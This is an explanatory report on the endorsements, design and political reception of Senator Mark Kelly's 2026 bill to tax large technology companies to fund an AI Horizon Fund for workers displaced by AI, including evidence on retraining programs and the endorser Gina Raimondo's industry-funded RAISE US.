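# Endorsements and political reception of Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act

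## What the bill would do and how it came about

US Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would place three new taxes on the largest technology companies and put the money into a federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund. The fund would pay for training, service jobs, small-business support and higher unemployment benefits as artificial intelligence changes the labor market.

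Kelly is a former Space Shuttle pilot and a possible presidential candidate in 2028. As Roll Call reported in *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), he proposed the bill when Democrats had no agreed plan for AI safety or AI's economic effects. Union leaders, former federal officials and Arizona politicians endorsed it on the day he introduced it, though it had no cosponsors.

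### From roadmap to bill

Senator Mark Kelly first proposed the fund a year before the bill, in *AI for America*, a policy paper he called a roadmap. He released it on 17 September 2025, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Sen. Kelly Unveils "AI for America" Plan*. In the paper, Kelly complained that Washington had plenty of AI roadmaps but that few of them dealt with who would pay. He proposed that the companies that build and deploy AI should pay, because they rely on skilled workers, a working power grid, clean water and a public willing to put up with their growth. He argued that spending money on those things would protect the industry as well as everyone else.

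Much of the paper concerns workers. Kelly cited a projection of 12 million job transitions by 2030, which includes people who change jobs as some fields grow and others shrink, as well as those who are laid off. For workers who lose their jobs, he proposed an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance. The precedent he had in mind was Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, which he said was underfunded and too often failed the people it served. He also wanted more union apprenticeships, credentials that employers in other states would recognize, AI literacy courses through public job centers, and better federal data on retraining and job losses. A separate chapter covered data centers and their electricity demand.

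In the roadmap, Kelly listed three things on which Congress might base the companies' payments: heavy use of public resources such as power, water and land; profits from digital advertising tools that run on AI; and windfalls in AI revenue. He attached no rates and called the list "a starting point for conversation". He was firmer in wanting the fund's spending to be mandatory, meaning it would continue from year to year without a fresh vote in the annual appropriations process.

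The proposal stayed at that stage for months. In the first half of 2026, the Bloomberg Tax article *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that nobody had yet formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress, and it mentioned Kelly's fund only as a suggestion.

Kelly announced the bill on the Senate floor on 22 September 2026, two days before introducing it. The long extracts in Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026) open with his memories of sitting on top of a fueled space shuttle, and much of the rest attacks other politicians for ignoring warnings about AI. He criticized President Trump for calling Americans' fears of AI a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson for putting the subject off until after a seven-week recess. Kelly argued briefly for taxing AI companies, saying they had trained their technology on humanity's research, knowledge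 and work and ought to give back some of the resulting wealth.

This justification differs from the one he offered a year earlier. In 2025 Kelly asked AI companies to be "good partners", and the press release for his roadmap, *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work*, describes a fund financed by their "contributions". In the 2026 speech he talked of "holding the tech industries accountable", and he titled the bill's announcement *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The earlier wording left room for something short of a tax, but the bill would impose one.

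### The three taxes

Roll Call reports that the bill would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage as measured by the data that systems generate, and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The report gives no rates or threshold, and describes the payers only as the largest technology companies. The bill's own text is evidently more specific, since Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in a statement in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

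**The digital advertising tax** would apply to companies' revenue from online advertising. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are the obvious payers because most of their income comes from advertising, and Amazon also sells a lot of it. In his roadmap, Kelly had suggested taxing profits, but the bill taxes revenue, so a company would owe the tax before subtracting its costs. He had also limited the idea to advertising tools that run on AI, but Roll Call's description of the bill does not include that restriction.

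How much companies would owe under such a tax depends almost entirely on the two missing numbers, the rate and the threshold. A House bill introduced the previous year by Congressman Jake Auchincloss shows how they work together. *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) describes a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion. A company with $2 billion in advertising revenue would owe nothing, and a company with $10 billion would owe half of the top $7.5 billion, or $3.75 billion. Auchincloss's bill is separate, and its figures don't indicate what rate or threshold Kelly chose.

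**The AI-usage tax** would apply to the amount of output that AI systems generate. The roadmap had no such tax, and its nearest idea was a charge for using power, water and land. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) reported that the bill would tax "computational processing" and defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, a choice he considered odd.

One taxable unit, 10 kilobytes, holds about 10,000 characters of plain English text, or some 1,700 words, at about one byte per character. AI companies measure and sell text by the token, which averages about three-quarters of a word, so a unit is roughly 2,200 tokens. Images and video take up far more space. A two-megabyte image, about the size of a photograph file, would count as 200 units, as much as the text of several novels, regardless of how much computing each required. If the tax applies to finished output, as Roll Call's phrase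 "generated data" suggests, a system that worked for an hour and returned a one-line answer would add almost nothing to the taxable total.

The yield depends just as much on the rate. Suppose a company's models wrote ten trillion tokens a day, or about 4.5 billion units. At a hypothetical rate of a tenth of a cent per unit, the company would owe about $1.6 billion a year. At one cent, it would owe $16 billion. Tom Steyer also proposed a tax on usage in his campaign for governor of California. He would charge a "fraction of a cent" on large-scale corporate use of AI, though Bloomberg Tax noted that he had not said what fraction.

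**The excess profits tax** would apply to profits above a level that the law defines as normal. Legislators can set that level in several ways, such as a fixed return on a company's invested capital or its average profit in an earlier period. With a hypothetical normal return of 10 percent, a company with $100 billion of capital and $25 billion of profit would pay the tax only on the $15 billion above its normal profit of $10 billion. A company making a loss would owe nothing.

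That last case includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the best-known names in the field. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey of options from Vanderbilt University, pointed out that these companies were not profitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. The profits were at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell the computing infrastructure behind AI or the products that deliver it to customers. Whether the excess profits tax would reach them depends on how the bill defines an AI firm and whether it counts all of a firm's profits or only those from AI.

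How much an excess profits tax would raise also depends on how it defines profit. The ordinary federal corporate income tax rate is 21 percent, but Ramzanali cited calculations by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, that put the effective rate at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. Deductions and credits account for the difference. A tax on income after the same deductions would raise much less than one on the profits that companies report to their shareholders.

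Only one of the three taxes that would finance Kelly's fund depends on profits, although Roll Call wrote that the fund would depend on AI firms seeing high profits. An unprofitable company whose models produce a lot of text would still owe the AI-usage tax if it was large enough for the bill to cover, and an advertising business would owe tax on its sales even in a year when it lost money. Without the AI-usage tax, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might pay very little into the fund while they were losing money.

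Local coverage may have given readers a firmer idea of who would pay than the reporting supports. In *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, an article for the Phoenix radio station KTAR, O'Sullivan (2026) explained "Big Tech" by listing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The list is the station's interpretation of the phrase, not the bill's legal definition. It leaves out Amazon and Nvidia, two of the most profitable companies in the business.

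### The fund, the advance and the council

A federal trust fund is a Treasury account for money from particular taxes, and that money can be spent only on purposes Congress has set in law. Drivers pay into one when they buy gasoline, and the money goes to roads and transit. The AI Horizon Fund would work the same way, but technology companies would pay into it.

Because new taxes take time to bring in money, Kelly's bill would start the fund with a $30 billion appropriation from the Treasury, which the fund would repay over time from its tax receipts. This is in effect a loan from taxpayers in general, who would get all of it back only if the three taxes raise enough. Repayment would also leave less money for the programs. If the fund repaid the money over ten years without interest, to take an illustrative schedule, the first $3 billion of each year's receipts would go to the Treasury before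 any worker benefited. In his roadmap, Kelly had suggested another source of starting capital, money that Congress had set aside for federal programs that are no longer useful.

A council would oversee the fund. Roll Call describes its members as AI experts, including some from labor, higher education and workforce development. In the roadmap, Kelly had also wanted advice from industry and a structure that would insulate the fund from short-term political and business pressure. Roll Call's list doesn't mention industry, but it may not be complete. The bill's purposes are broad. The money is meant to "expand economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits" and to reduce the harms that come with the spread of AI, so a council that could decide how to divide it would have real power over which workers gained.

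### What the money would pay for

The most unusual item is a grant program for what the bill calls "paid service-to-career pathways". Participants would do paid service work leading to permanent jobs that depend on human judgment, trust, physical presence and personal relationships. Care work and teaching would seem to fit, though these examples are not from the bill. Al Sharpton, president of the National Action Network, a civil rights organization, described the program in his supporting statement as paid work that carries a credential. Sperling read it as a large expansion of national service, and saw its main use as giving first jobs to young people who are losing entry-level opportunities to AI. They would gain work experience and learn to exercise judgment, as people traditionally have in junior office jobs.

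In his speech, Kelly stressed the bill's training provisions. According to Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, the bill covers education after high school, job training, basic knowledge of AI and the needs of people in the middle of their careers. Other supporters mentioned apprenticeships. All of this closely follows the roadmap. The bill would also support entrepreneurship and small-business programs for people who would rather start a company than look for another employer.

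The fund in Kelly's roadmap was to pay for energy and water infrastructure as well as for workers, but the bill seems to have dropped the infrastructure spending. O'Sullivan described the new fund as covering both. Roll Call, which quoted from the bill's text, lists only worker and business programs as uses of the money and places clean energy and the power grid in Kelly's "broader AI plan". Roll Call is more reliable on this point because O'Sullivan wrote before Kelly introduced the bill and drew on the 2025 roadmap for background.

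The most expensive part of the bill is probably its increase in unemployment benefits. States run most of the unemployment insurance system, and *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) explains that the size and duration of benefits vary considerably from state to state. Kelly's bill would guarantee every eligible worker nationwide at least 75 percent of their former wages for 26 weeks. Roll Call describes this as a general increase that doesn't require workers to prove AI caused their layoffs. Such proof would often be hard to supply, because an employer who adopts AI and cuts staff in the same year may have had several reasons for the cuts.

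### What 75 percent would mean for one worker

At a replacement rate of 75 percent, a worker who earned $1,200 a week before losing a job would receive $900 a week, or $23,400 over 26 weeks. If the fund paid all of that, the $30 billion advance would cover about 1.28 million such workers.

Roll Call's account uses the word "increase," which suggests a cheaper arrangement in which the state keeps paying its usual benefit and the fund makes up the difference. The advance would then go further in states with more generous benefits. The table shows the calculation for three hypothetical state benefits, each lasting the full 26 weeks.

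| State's weekly benefit | Fund's weekly top-up | Top-up over 26 weeks | Workers the $30 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $600 | $15,600 | 1.92 million |
| $450 | $450 | $11,700 | 2.56 million |
| $600 | $300 | $7,800 | 3.85 million |

The fund would have to pay more per worker if a state stopped paying sooner. If the state paid $300 a week for only 20 weeks, the worker would receive $6,000 from the state and the other $17,400 from the fund, and the advance would cover about 1.72 million people. Higher earners would also cost the fund more, since three-quarters of a $3,000 weekly wage is $2,250. Roll Call does not mention a cap on the weekly payment. Without one, layoffs among well-paid office workers would drain the fund much faster than the same number of layoffs in a warehouse.

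All these counts are upper limits because they are based on spending the whole advance on unemployment benefits, with nothing left for training, service jobs or small businesses. They also cover only one round of payments. Each year, the fund would need $23.4 billion to support a million workers like the one in the example if it paid the full benefit, or $15.6 billion if the states contributed $300 a week per worker, plus whatever it owed the Treasury.

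It is unclear whether the three taxes could raise that much. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much it expected them to bring in each year, and the report appeared without an estimate. The companies most likely to pay are large enough to be worth taxing. According to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, two and a half times the size of the advance.

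## Who endorsed the bill and what they praised

Kelly's office published statements supporting the bill on 24 September 2026, the day he introduced it. The endorsers include union leaders, a civil rights leader, former economic officials, Arizona politicians and three people with ties to the technology industry: Gina Raimondo, Jon Shirley and Jason Goldman.

More endorsements followed within days. Targeted News Service carried a press release of 25 September in which Kelly announced support from academic experts and AI researchers, and on 28 September it carried another about labor and workforce leaders. The first document therefore does not list every supporter, and a name's absence from it does not indicate opposition.

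### The endorsers

The best-known labor endorsers are Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Sean O'Brien, general president of the Teamsters. Weingarten made a wider argument for regulation, saying that technology was changing classrooms and workplaces and that "unbridled markets" could not manage the change alone. She praised the bill for preparing people "at every stage of their careers". O'Brien praised its focus on "the dignity of work" and on supporting workers as their jobs change. His endorsement is of some political interest because he has courted Republicans as well as Democrats and spoke at the 2024 Republican National Convention.

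Two Arizona union locals also endorsed the bill: Local 99 of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), led by Jim McLaughlin, and Teamsters Local 104, whose principal officer is Karla Schumann. McLaughlin spoke for his local, not the national UFCW. Schumann was the most open about what unions might gain. She welcomed the bill's support for apprenticeships, many of which unions help to run, and predicted that with the bill "unions will continue to thrive for generations to come".

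Al Sharpton's civil rights organization, the National Action Network, sent Kelly a letter of support and a statement. Sharpton emphasized the safety net for people who lose work "through no fault of their own".

Gene Sperling, Bharat Ramamurti and Erika McEntarfer, who all held economic posts under Democratic presidents, praised the bill with varying warmth. Sperling called it "a major step forward". Ramamurti, deputy director of the National Economic Council under President Biden, said it "offers many good ideas". McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her in August 2025, said it was "good to see" policies for both new workers and people displaced in mid-career. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, praised Kelly for thinking carefully about job losses and costs but didn't single out any provision.

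Sperling directs the Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University, which arranged a public conversation with Kelly about the bill for 2 December 2026. The invitation, Economic Dignity Lab and Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Policies to Put Workers First in the AI Era* (2026), lists a panel afterwards on other ways to help workers adjust to AI, including a new proposal by Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft. Sperling evidently regards Kelly's bill as one good plan among several. The panelists include Maryland's labor secretary, two academic economists and a tax adviser to the Senate Finance Committee, but their participation shouldn't count as support for the bill.

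Three Arizona Democrats endorsed their fellow Democrat's bill: Attorney General Kris Mayes, Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego and Tucson Mayor Regina Romero. Mayes thanked Kelly for his leadership and said that Arizona needed to prepare for changes nobody could yet predict. Romero asked for "skills, support and opportunity" for workers in Tucson.

Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community near Phoenix, supported the bill and asked Congress to include tribal governments as it writes AI laws. He expects the bill to help tribal workers through training, apprenticeships and support for entrepreneurs. He was the only one of the Arizona leaders to mention the environment.

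Michael Crow, president of Arizona State University, called the bill "a critical step forward" and said its solutions matched the scale of the problem. He also said the university was committed to helping carry out the bill's education and workforce plans. Universities are likely candidates for training money, so Arizona State could benefit from the bill, as could unions that run apprenticeships. The endorsers may be right, but their financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence on training.

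### The supporters' case

The endorsers said they backed the bill mainly because the companies that profit from AI should pay, help should be in place before layoffs come, and workers should have a say.

To illustrate the argument about payment, suppose an insurance company replaces 100 claims clerks, each earning $1,200 a week, with an AI system. It saves $120,000 a week in wages, minus the cost of the system. If the state pays each clerk $450 a week in unemployment benefits, the clerks together lose $75,000 a week and the state's unemployment system pays out $45,000. The insurer's unemployment tax will usually rise after the layoffs, but often by less than the benefits cost. Much of the cost of the change therefore falls on people who had no part in the decision and get none of the savings.

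Kelly's bill would shift some of that cost to the AI Horizon Fund. With benefits at 75 percent of former wages, the clerks would together lose $30,000 a week instead of $75,000. The fund would pay the extra $45,000 if the state kept paying its usual benefit. Sharpton described this as an obligation that companies profiting from AI have to the workers it displaces. Sperling similarly praised the bill for collecting money from "those profiting from AI-induced displacement".

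The taxes don't follow that reasoning exactly. In the example, the insurer makes the layoffs and saves the wages, but it would owe nothing because it isn't a large technology company. Its AI supplier would pay if the bill covered it. So would a company that earns its money from online advertising, whether or not its products had caused anyone to lose a job. The higher unemployment benefits would also go to people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

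Gallego's reason for support fits the bill better. She welcomed Kelly's commitment to investing "some of the profits from artificial intelligence" in workers whom the technology will affect. On this view, the companies should contribute because they are profiting greatly from AI, and nobody has to trace a particular layoff to a particular product. Heather Boushey, an economist who served on President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, began with the same contrast between AI's gains and the workers it affects in *Supporting Workers in an AI World* (2026), a sympathetic Kleinman Center for Energy Policy post about the bill. She wrote that the value of companies linked to AI had risen by $27 trillion in three years. That figure measures investors' gains rather than what the bill could tax, since a shareholder whose stock had tripled would owe nothing.

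Mayes, Ramamurti and Goldman stressed the need to act early. The practical case for acting early is that governments are slow to build the systems that deliver help. When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, lawmakers wanted to replace the wages that unemployed workers had lost. Many states' computer systems couldn't calculate a different supplement for each person, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Some people received more than they had earned at work, and others much less. Kelly's guarantee of 75 percent of former wages would require the individual calculations that many states couldn't do in 2020, and preparing for them would be much easier before a wave of layoffs than during one.

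In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Their appeal came two months before Kelly introduced his bill, so it supports early action but does not endorse his particular taxes or programs. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a research paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses does not justify inaction.

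Uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs matters less for the bill's unemployment benefits than for its training. Spending on benefits depends on how many people are out of work, so the higher benefits would cost less if AI destroyed few jobs. Training is harder to get right in advance, because a college could spend two years building a course for an occupation that AI then takes over, wasting its money and its students' time.

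The endorsers' third reason, a say for workers, covers both how the government spends the fund and how employers introduce AI. Weingarten praised Kelly for "bringing labor and workers to the table", and O'Brien, Romero and McLaughlin made similar points. Roll Call described a council with members from labor that would oversee the fund. The council would give workers' representatives influence over spending, but it wouldn't by itself give a warehouse worker any influence over how an employer introduces AI. O'Brien seemed to have the workplace in mind, since he spoke of "responsible implementation".

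### Who mentioned the taxes

Most of the endorsers didn't discuss the bill's three new taxes. The table sorts 14 of the statements that Senator Mark Kelly's office published on 24 September. It leaves out the three endorsers with technology ties. Of those three, Shirley and Goldman said the industry should pay, and Raimondo didn't address the question.

| Endorser | What they praised | What they said about who pays |
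|---|---|---|
| Weingarten | Skills throughout a career, a role for labor | A "Big Tech tax" would contribute |
| Sperling | New careers, national service, unemployment benefits | Those profiting from displacement would help pay |
| Romero | Skills and support for workers | "AI corporations" would pay |
| Sharpton | Training, paid work with a credential, the safety net | Companies profiting from AI have an obligation to displaced workers |
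| Gallego | Investment in workers | Some AI profits should go to workers |
| McLaughlin | A voice for workers | Big technology companies should be accountable |
| O'Brien | Good jobs, a role for workers | Nothing |
| Schumann | A fund for workers, apprenticeships | Nothing |
| McEntarfer | Help for new and mid-career workers | Nothing |
| Ramamurti | Ideas for making AI adoption pro-worker | Nothing |
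| Eoyang | Kelly's attention to job losses and costs | Nothing |
| Mayes | Kelly's leadership, early preparation | Nothing |
| Lewis | Training, including for tribal workers | Nothing |
| Crow | AI literacy, training, higher education | Nothing |

Weingarten, Sperling and Romero said plainly that the industry would pay. Sharpton, Gallego and McLaughlin suggested this less specifically by referring to the companies' obligations, profits or accountability, though McLaughlin's "accountable" could as easily refer to regulation as to a tax. The other eight praised the programs, the general aim or Kelly himself.

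The endorsers' silence about the taxes isn't evidence that they dislike them. These are short statements written for a senator's publicity, and people usually write about the part of a bill they know best. A university president would naturally talk about education. Anyone who strongly objected to the taxes could also easily have declined to endorse the bill, so it is reasonable to assume that all 14 can at least tolerate them.

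O'Brien's and Crow's statements, though, don't show that they support taxing AI. Even the endorsers who welcomed having the industry pay didn't say which tax they preferred. Weingarten was the only one of the 14 to use the word "tax", and she used it in the singular. Sperling came closest to commenting on the design when he praised the detail of the revenue proposals. None of the endorsers specifically defended the AI-usage tax, and nothing in their statements suggests that any of them would object if Congress replaced it with another levy on large technology companies.

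### Support for Kelly's earlier work

A year earlier, nearly two dozen public figures had endorsed Kelly's AI for America roadmap, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents ‘AI for America’ roadmap*. They included former acting Labor Secretary Julie Su, University of Arizona President Suresh Garimella, and Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization. Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News*, a collection of press coverage and posts on X, also includes praise from former President Barack Obama, Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs, and the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

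None of this support automatically extends to the bill. Su said Kelly's proposals would make "those who profit from AI take responsibility" for sharing the gains with workers, which could also describe the 2026 bill. But she was speaking about a paper that set no tax rates and offered several ways for companies to contribute. Someone could support that idea and still think a tax on AI output was a bad way to carry it out.

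Some of the roadmap's supporters also praised the infrastructure plans that the bill seems to have dropped. Hobbs welcomed the roadmap's ideas for investing in energy. Third Way, a center-left think tank, said Democrats needed to keep water and electricity affordable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, liked the idea of a "partnership with industry" to build infrastructure and support workers, although the tax on companies would be compulsory.

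Other comments were more encouragement than endorsement. Obama wrote that the country needed "more ideas like the ones" Kelly had outlined. Acemoglu called the roadmap an "interesting report" and "a good starting point". He noted its emphasis on companies' responsibility to strengthen the workforce and infrastructure that had given the United States its advantage, but didn't endorse a particular way of making them pay.

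Crow, McLaughlin, Ramamurti and the Teamsters praised both the 2025 roadmap and the 2026 bill, so the change from "contributions" to taxes didn't drive them away. Their praise didn't visibly change either. In 2025 the Teamsters wrote that AI must protect and create good jobs and that organized labor needed to be "at the table", and O'Brien made the same two points about the bill. Ramamurti found "some great ideas" in the roadmap and "many good ideas" in the bill. Their statements about the bill give little indication of what they think of the new taxes.

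The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has also praised Kelly, but for a letter to the Trump administration rather than for the bill. Kelly and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, wrote it after the AFL-CIO published principles on AI at work as part of its Workers First Initiative on AI. They asked the administration to adopt worker-centered rules of this kind in federal policy and purchasing. According to Kelly's *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, they wanted workers to know how employers use AI and what data those employers collect. They also wanted human judgment to stay central, and workers to have some recourse when an automated system affects their assignments, evaluations or employment.

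Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, praised the letter, commending both lawmakers for "standing with workers", a comment that FedScoop also reported. The administration could do what the letter asked without raising a tax or creating a trust fund, and a Republican could sign it without supporting either. Kelly's office described the letter as part of his broader AI for America effort, so readers might mistake Shuler's praise for an endorsement of the whole effort.

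The American Federation of Teachers and the UFCW both belong to the AFL-CIO, but the AFL-CIO takes its own positions, and Weingarten's endorsement doesn't commit it. Its technology institute helped lead a joint appeal to Congress in 2026, which the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces. The organizations were concerned about how employers use AI and about risks such as discrimination and loss of workers' rights. Their appeal was about AI legislation in general and doesn't show whether they would support Kelly's bill.

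Kelly has a separate bill on AI and employment with Indiana's two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Todd Young. His announcement, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, describes it as a measure to authorize and modernize federal labor market surveys. Better statistics and the AFL-CIO's principles attract support more easily than new taxes do.

### Does training help displaced workers?

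Weingarten, Lewis, Schumann and Crow praised the bill's training provisions, and Sharpton said it would put "real money" behind job training. They assumed that training helps people who lose their jobs. Past federal programs have had mixed results, which depend heavily on the kind of training.

Supporters tend to blame poor results on inadequate funding. Their usual example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, the precedent Kelly cited in his roadmap. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, argued that the program covered too few people, paid them too little, offered inadequate training and connected too few of them to good jobs. If Kelly and the think tank are right, a larger and better-run program should do more. Controlled studies are the best way to test this, because they compare people who were offered help with similar people who weren't.

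The Department of Labor paid for a large experiment on its main job training programs. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Fortson and colleagues randomly assigned people who went to public job centers in 28 local areas to three groups and followed them. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus federal money for training.

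After 30 months, people with access to individual help had earned more than those with basic services alone. Access to training money produced no further gain. This is discouraging for anyone who expects training grants to work by themselves, but it doesn't prove that training is useless. Many people without access to the federal money found training elsewhere, and many with access didn't use it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering the grants, which is smaller than the effect of training someone who would otherwise have had none. Thirty months is also a short time to recover wages lost while studying.

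Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance have reached conflicting conclusions. Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar unemployed workers outside the program and found that the participants were still earning less after four years. But people chose whether to take part, and those with the worst job prospects may have been the most likely to sign up, which would make the program look worse than it was.

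Benjamin Hyman got around that problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Laid-off workers could join the program only if a federal investigator found that trade had caused their layoffs. Some investigators approved far more cases than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random. Hyman could therefore compare workers approved by lenient investigators with similar workers rejected by strict ones. Using records on about 300,000 displaced workers, he estimated that the program raised a participant's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the end of the decade.

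Hyman's result is good news for Kelly's supporters, but it measures the effect of all of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid people an income while they trained, so it doesn't show what the courses would have achieved alone. The gains also faded, which suggests that one round of training may not last a career. That could be a serious problem if AI keeps changing which skills employers want.

The strongest results come from sectoral programs, which prepare people for specific jobs in industries where employers are hiring. These programs usually screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, and help with problems such as child care or transportation. Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of several of them in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Earnings gains ranged from a little over 10 percent to more than 30 percent. The programs raised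 earnings both by helping more people find work and by getting people into better-paid occupations.

Year Up is relevant to Sperling's concern about people who can't find a first job. It offers young adults about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship. Fein and Hamadyk's *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth* (2018) describes a trial that assigned some 2,500 applicants aged 18 to 24 by lottery to either the program or a comparison group. Soon after the program ended, applicants offered a place were earning about $1,900 more per quarter than the comparison group, an increase of roughly half.

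Year Up cost about $28,000 per participant, though employers covered much of that by paying for interns. If the AI Horizon Fund had to pay the full amount, its $30 billion advance would train about 1.07 million people and leave nothing for unemployment benefits. Screening would also limit the number who could benefit, since a program that admits the applicants most likely to succeed may get excellent results but have little to offer the people it turns away.

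These results also may not apply well to workers displaced by AI. The sectoral trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers and young people, for whom a first job in a better industry can mean a large raise. A 50-year-old accountant who loses a well-paid job may have to take a pay cut even after successful retraining. Year Up's students trained mainly for entry-level work in information technology and business, and AI can now do a good deal of that work. The bill's plan to steer people toward jobs that depend on physical presence and personal relationships may be sensible, but many of those jobs, including many in care work, pay poorly.

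Based on the evidence, Kelly's supporters have reason to favor training that employers help design, combined with individual advice and enough income to live on, but much less reason to expect results from general training grants. The length of the bill's unemployment guarantee could also matter. It lasts 26 weeks, while Trade Adjustment Assistance could support workers in approved training for well over a year. A laid-off worker who immediately began a one-year course would exhaust the guarantee halfway through and would need a training grant that covered living costs, or some other income, to finish.

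## Gina Raimondo, RAISE US and the AI companies

Gina Raimondo has the closest current ties of any endorser to the companies Kelly wants to tax. She was governor of Rhode Island and President Biden's commerce secretary, and now runs RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adjust to AI and receives money from Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other large companies. Her statement of support does not show that the industry accepts the bill's taxes.

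### What Raimondo endorsed

Senator Mark Kelly's office listed Raimondo's statement first in its collection. She called on legislators in Washington and the states to act now, and warned that the country can't leave workers behind, "as we have in the past", if it wants to win the global competition in AI. She applauded Kelly for his leadership and "for his legislation to make sure that AI works for working people".

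In those words, Raimondo endorsed the bill as well as its sponsor. But she didn't say that the bill raises money, or mention the three taxes, the AI Horizon Fund or any of the programs.

RAISE US itself doesn't appear to have endorsed the bill. Raimondo wrote in the first person, and the organization's name appears only in her job title. Other endorsers made clear when they spoke for a group. Stephen Roe Lewis, for example, wrote "on behalf of the Gila River Indian Community", and Karla Schumann wrote that "Teamsters Local 104 supports" the bill.

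RAISE US also had reasons to stay out of it. In June, Chalfant asked Raimondo about the government taking stakes in AI companies (*Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, 2026). Raimondo said the idea made her "queasy", but that she was speaking as a former governor and Cabinet official because RAISE US was "not planning to wade into the national tax debate". Kelly's bill, which includes three new federal taxes, is part of that debate.

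Raimondo's co-founder, Eric Holcomb, is a Republican former governor of Indiana. He said in the Maryland Governor's Office announcement *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership with RAISE US* that workforce development gets done in the states, "not by mandates from Washington". Kelly's guarantee of 75 percent of former wages would be such a mandate.

### What RAISE US does and who pays for it

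Raimondo and Holcomb launched RAISE US on 25 June 2026 with more than $500 million in commitments and a goal of $1 billion over several years. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), the organization will work with governors and employers to test new kinds of training and support, measure whether workers find and keep good jobs, and expand the programs that succeed.

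The first pilots are in Arkansas and Utah, which have Republican governors, and Connecticut and Maryland, which have Democratic ones. The launch announcement gave the most detail about Arkansas and Maryland. In Arkansas, RAISE US is supporting a career platform that uses AI to direct students and jobseekers toward training linked to employers. In Maryland, it will help extend the state's service-year program into health care and education, set up a competitive fund for new ways of helping people change careers, and help displaced workers start businesses.

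The Maryland plans closely resemble two parts of Kelly's bill, the paid service-to-career pathways and the small-business programs. Raimondo could easily support the bill for those parts alone, because it would spend federal money on ideas her organization is already testing.

The organization's main backers, which it calls anchor partners, include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The bill might tax the first three, as well as OpenAI, which is closely linked to the foundation. Amazon and Microsoft have large profits to tax, while the AI-usage tax would be a greater threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

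Google, another likely taxpayer, joined in the fall. Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, reported on 29 October that Google, Apple, AT&T, Walmart and the Bezos family had made new commitments, bringing the total to more than $735 million. The announcement came five weeks after Kelly introduced his bill, but Allen's report doesn't connect the two, and gifts of this size usually take months to arrange. RAISE US doesn't disclose individual donations, so outsiders can't compare what Google gave with what it might owe in tax.

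RAISE US has a Policy Lab that will test ideas and make recommendations to governments and businesses, and it won't use corporate contributions to fund the lab. This rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but some conflict remains because the lab belongs to an organization that gets much of its money from companies. If the lab's researchers concluded that AI companies should pay a new tax, RAISE US would have to publish advice that could cost its donors billions of dollars.

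### Voluntary gifts and compulsory taxes

Kelly and Raimondo both want companies to help pay for the transition, but they disagree about how much to rely on goodwill. Kelly said in his Senate speech that "we can't expect corporations to help us out of the goodness of their hearts," Roll Call reported. Three months earlier, in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), Raimondo argued for starting with private money.

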